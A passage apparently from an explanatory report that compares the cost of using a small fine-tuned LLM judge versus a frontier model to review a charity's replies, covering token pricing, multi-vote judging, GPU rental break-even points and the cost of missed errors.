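| 1,000 tokens | $0.015 | 207,000 reviews | Never |
| 4,000 tokens | $0.06 | 50,000 | 68,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | $0.15 | 20,000 | 22,000 |

With 32 votes, the small judge writes 16,000 tokens, which cost more than 1,000 tokens from the frontier model. Using 32 votes raised the accuracy of J1's 70B judge by less than a point, so one vote is the better choice for most uses. The formula also leaves out the tokens each judge reads, which can add more to the cost than the tokens it writes if the prompt includes a long tenancy agreement.

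Qin and colleagues measured a much larger cost gap. Judging all 131 programming problems cost $106.48 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.23 with JURIST, or about 81 cents and a fifth of a cent per problem. The frontier model is expensive because each problem takes up to six comparisons of long programs. At that rate, $3,000 of training would pay for itself after about 3,700 problems.

But $0.23 buys only seven minutes on the GPU, so the figure holds only if the GPU is busy the whole time and someone else pays for it afterwards. Renting a GPU around the clock would cost the charity about $1,460 a month, or 24 cents per reply at 200 replies a day. That is four times the cost of a frontier review with 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The GPU would cost less than the frontier reviews only above about 800 replies a day, and the charity would still have to recover the cost of training. The charity could avoid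 this problem if a provider hosted the small judge and charged by the token.

Mistakes can cost more than running either model. If the cheaper reviewer misses one more wrong notice period per 1,000 replies than the frontier reviewer, and each miss costs $200 to put right, that adds 20 cents to the average cost of a reply. The frontier review costs 6 cents in total, so a difference in accuracy too small for any of these benchmarks to detect could decide which reviewer costs less overall.
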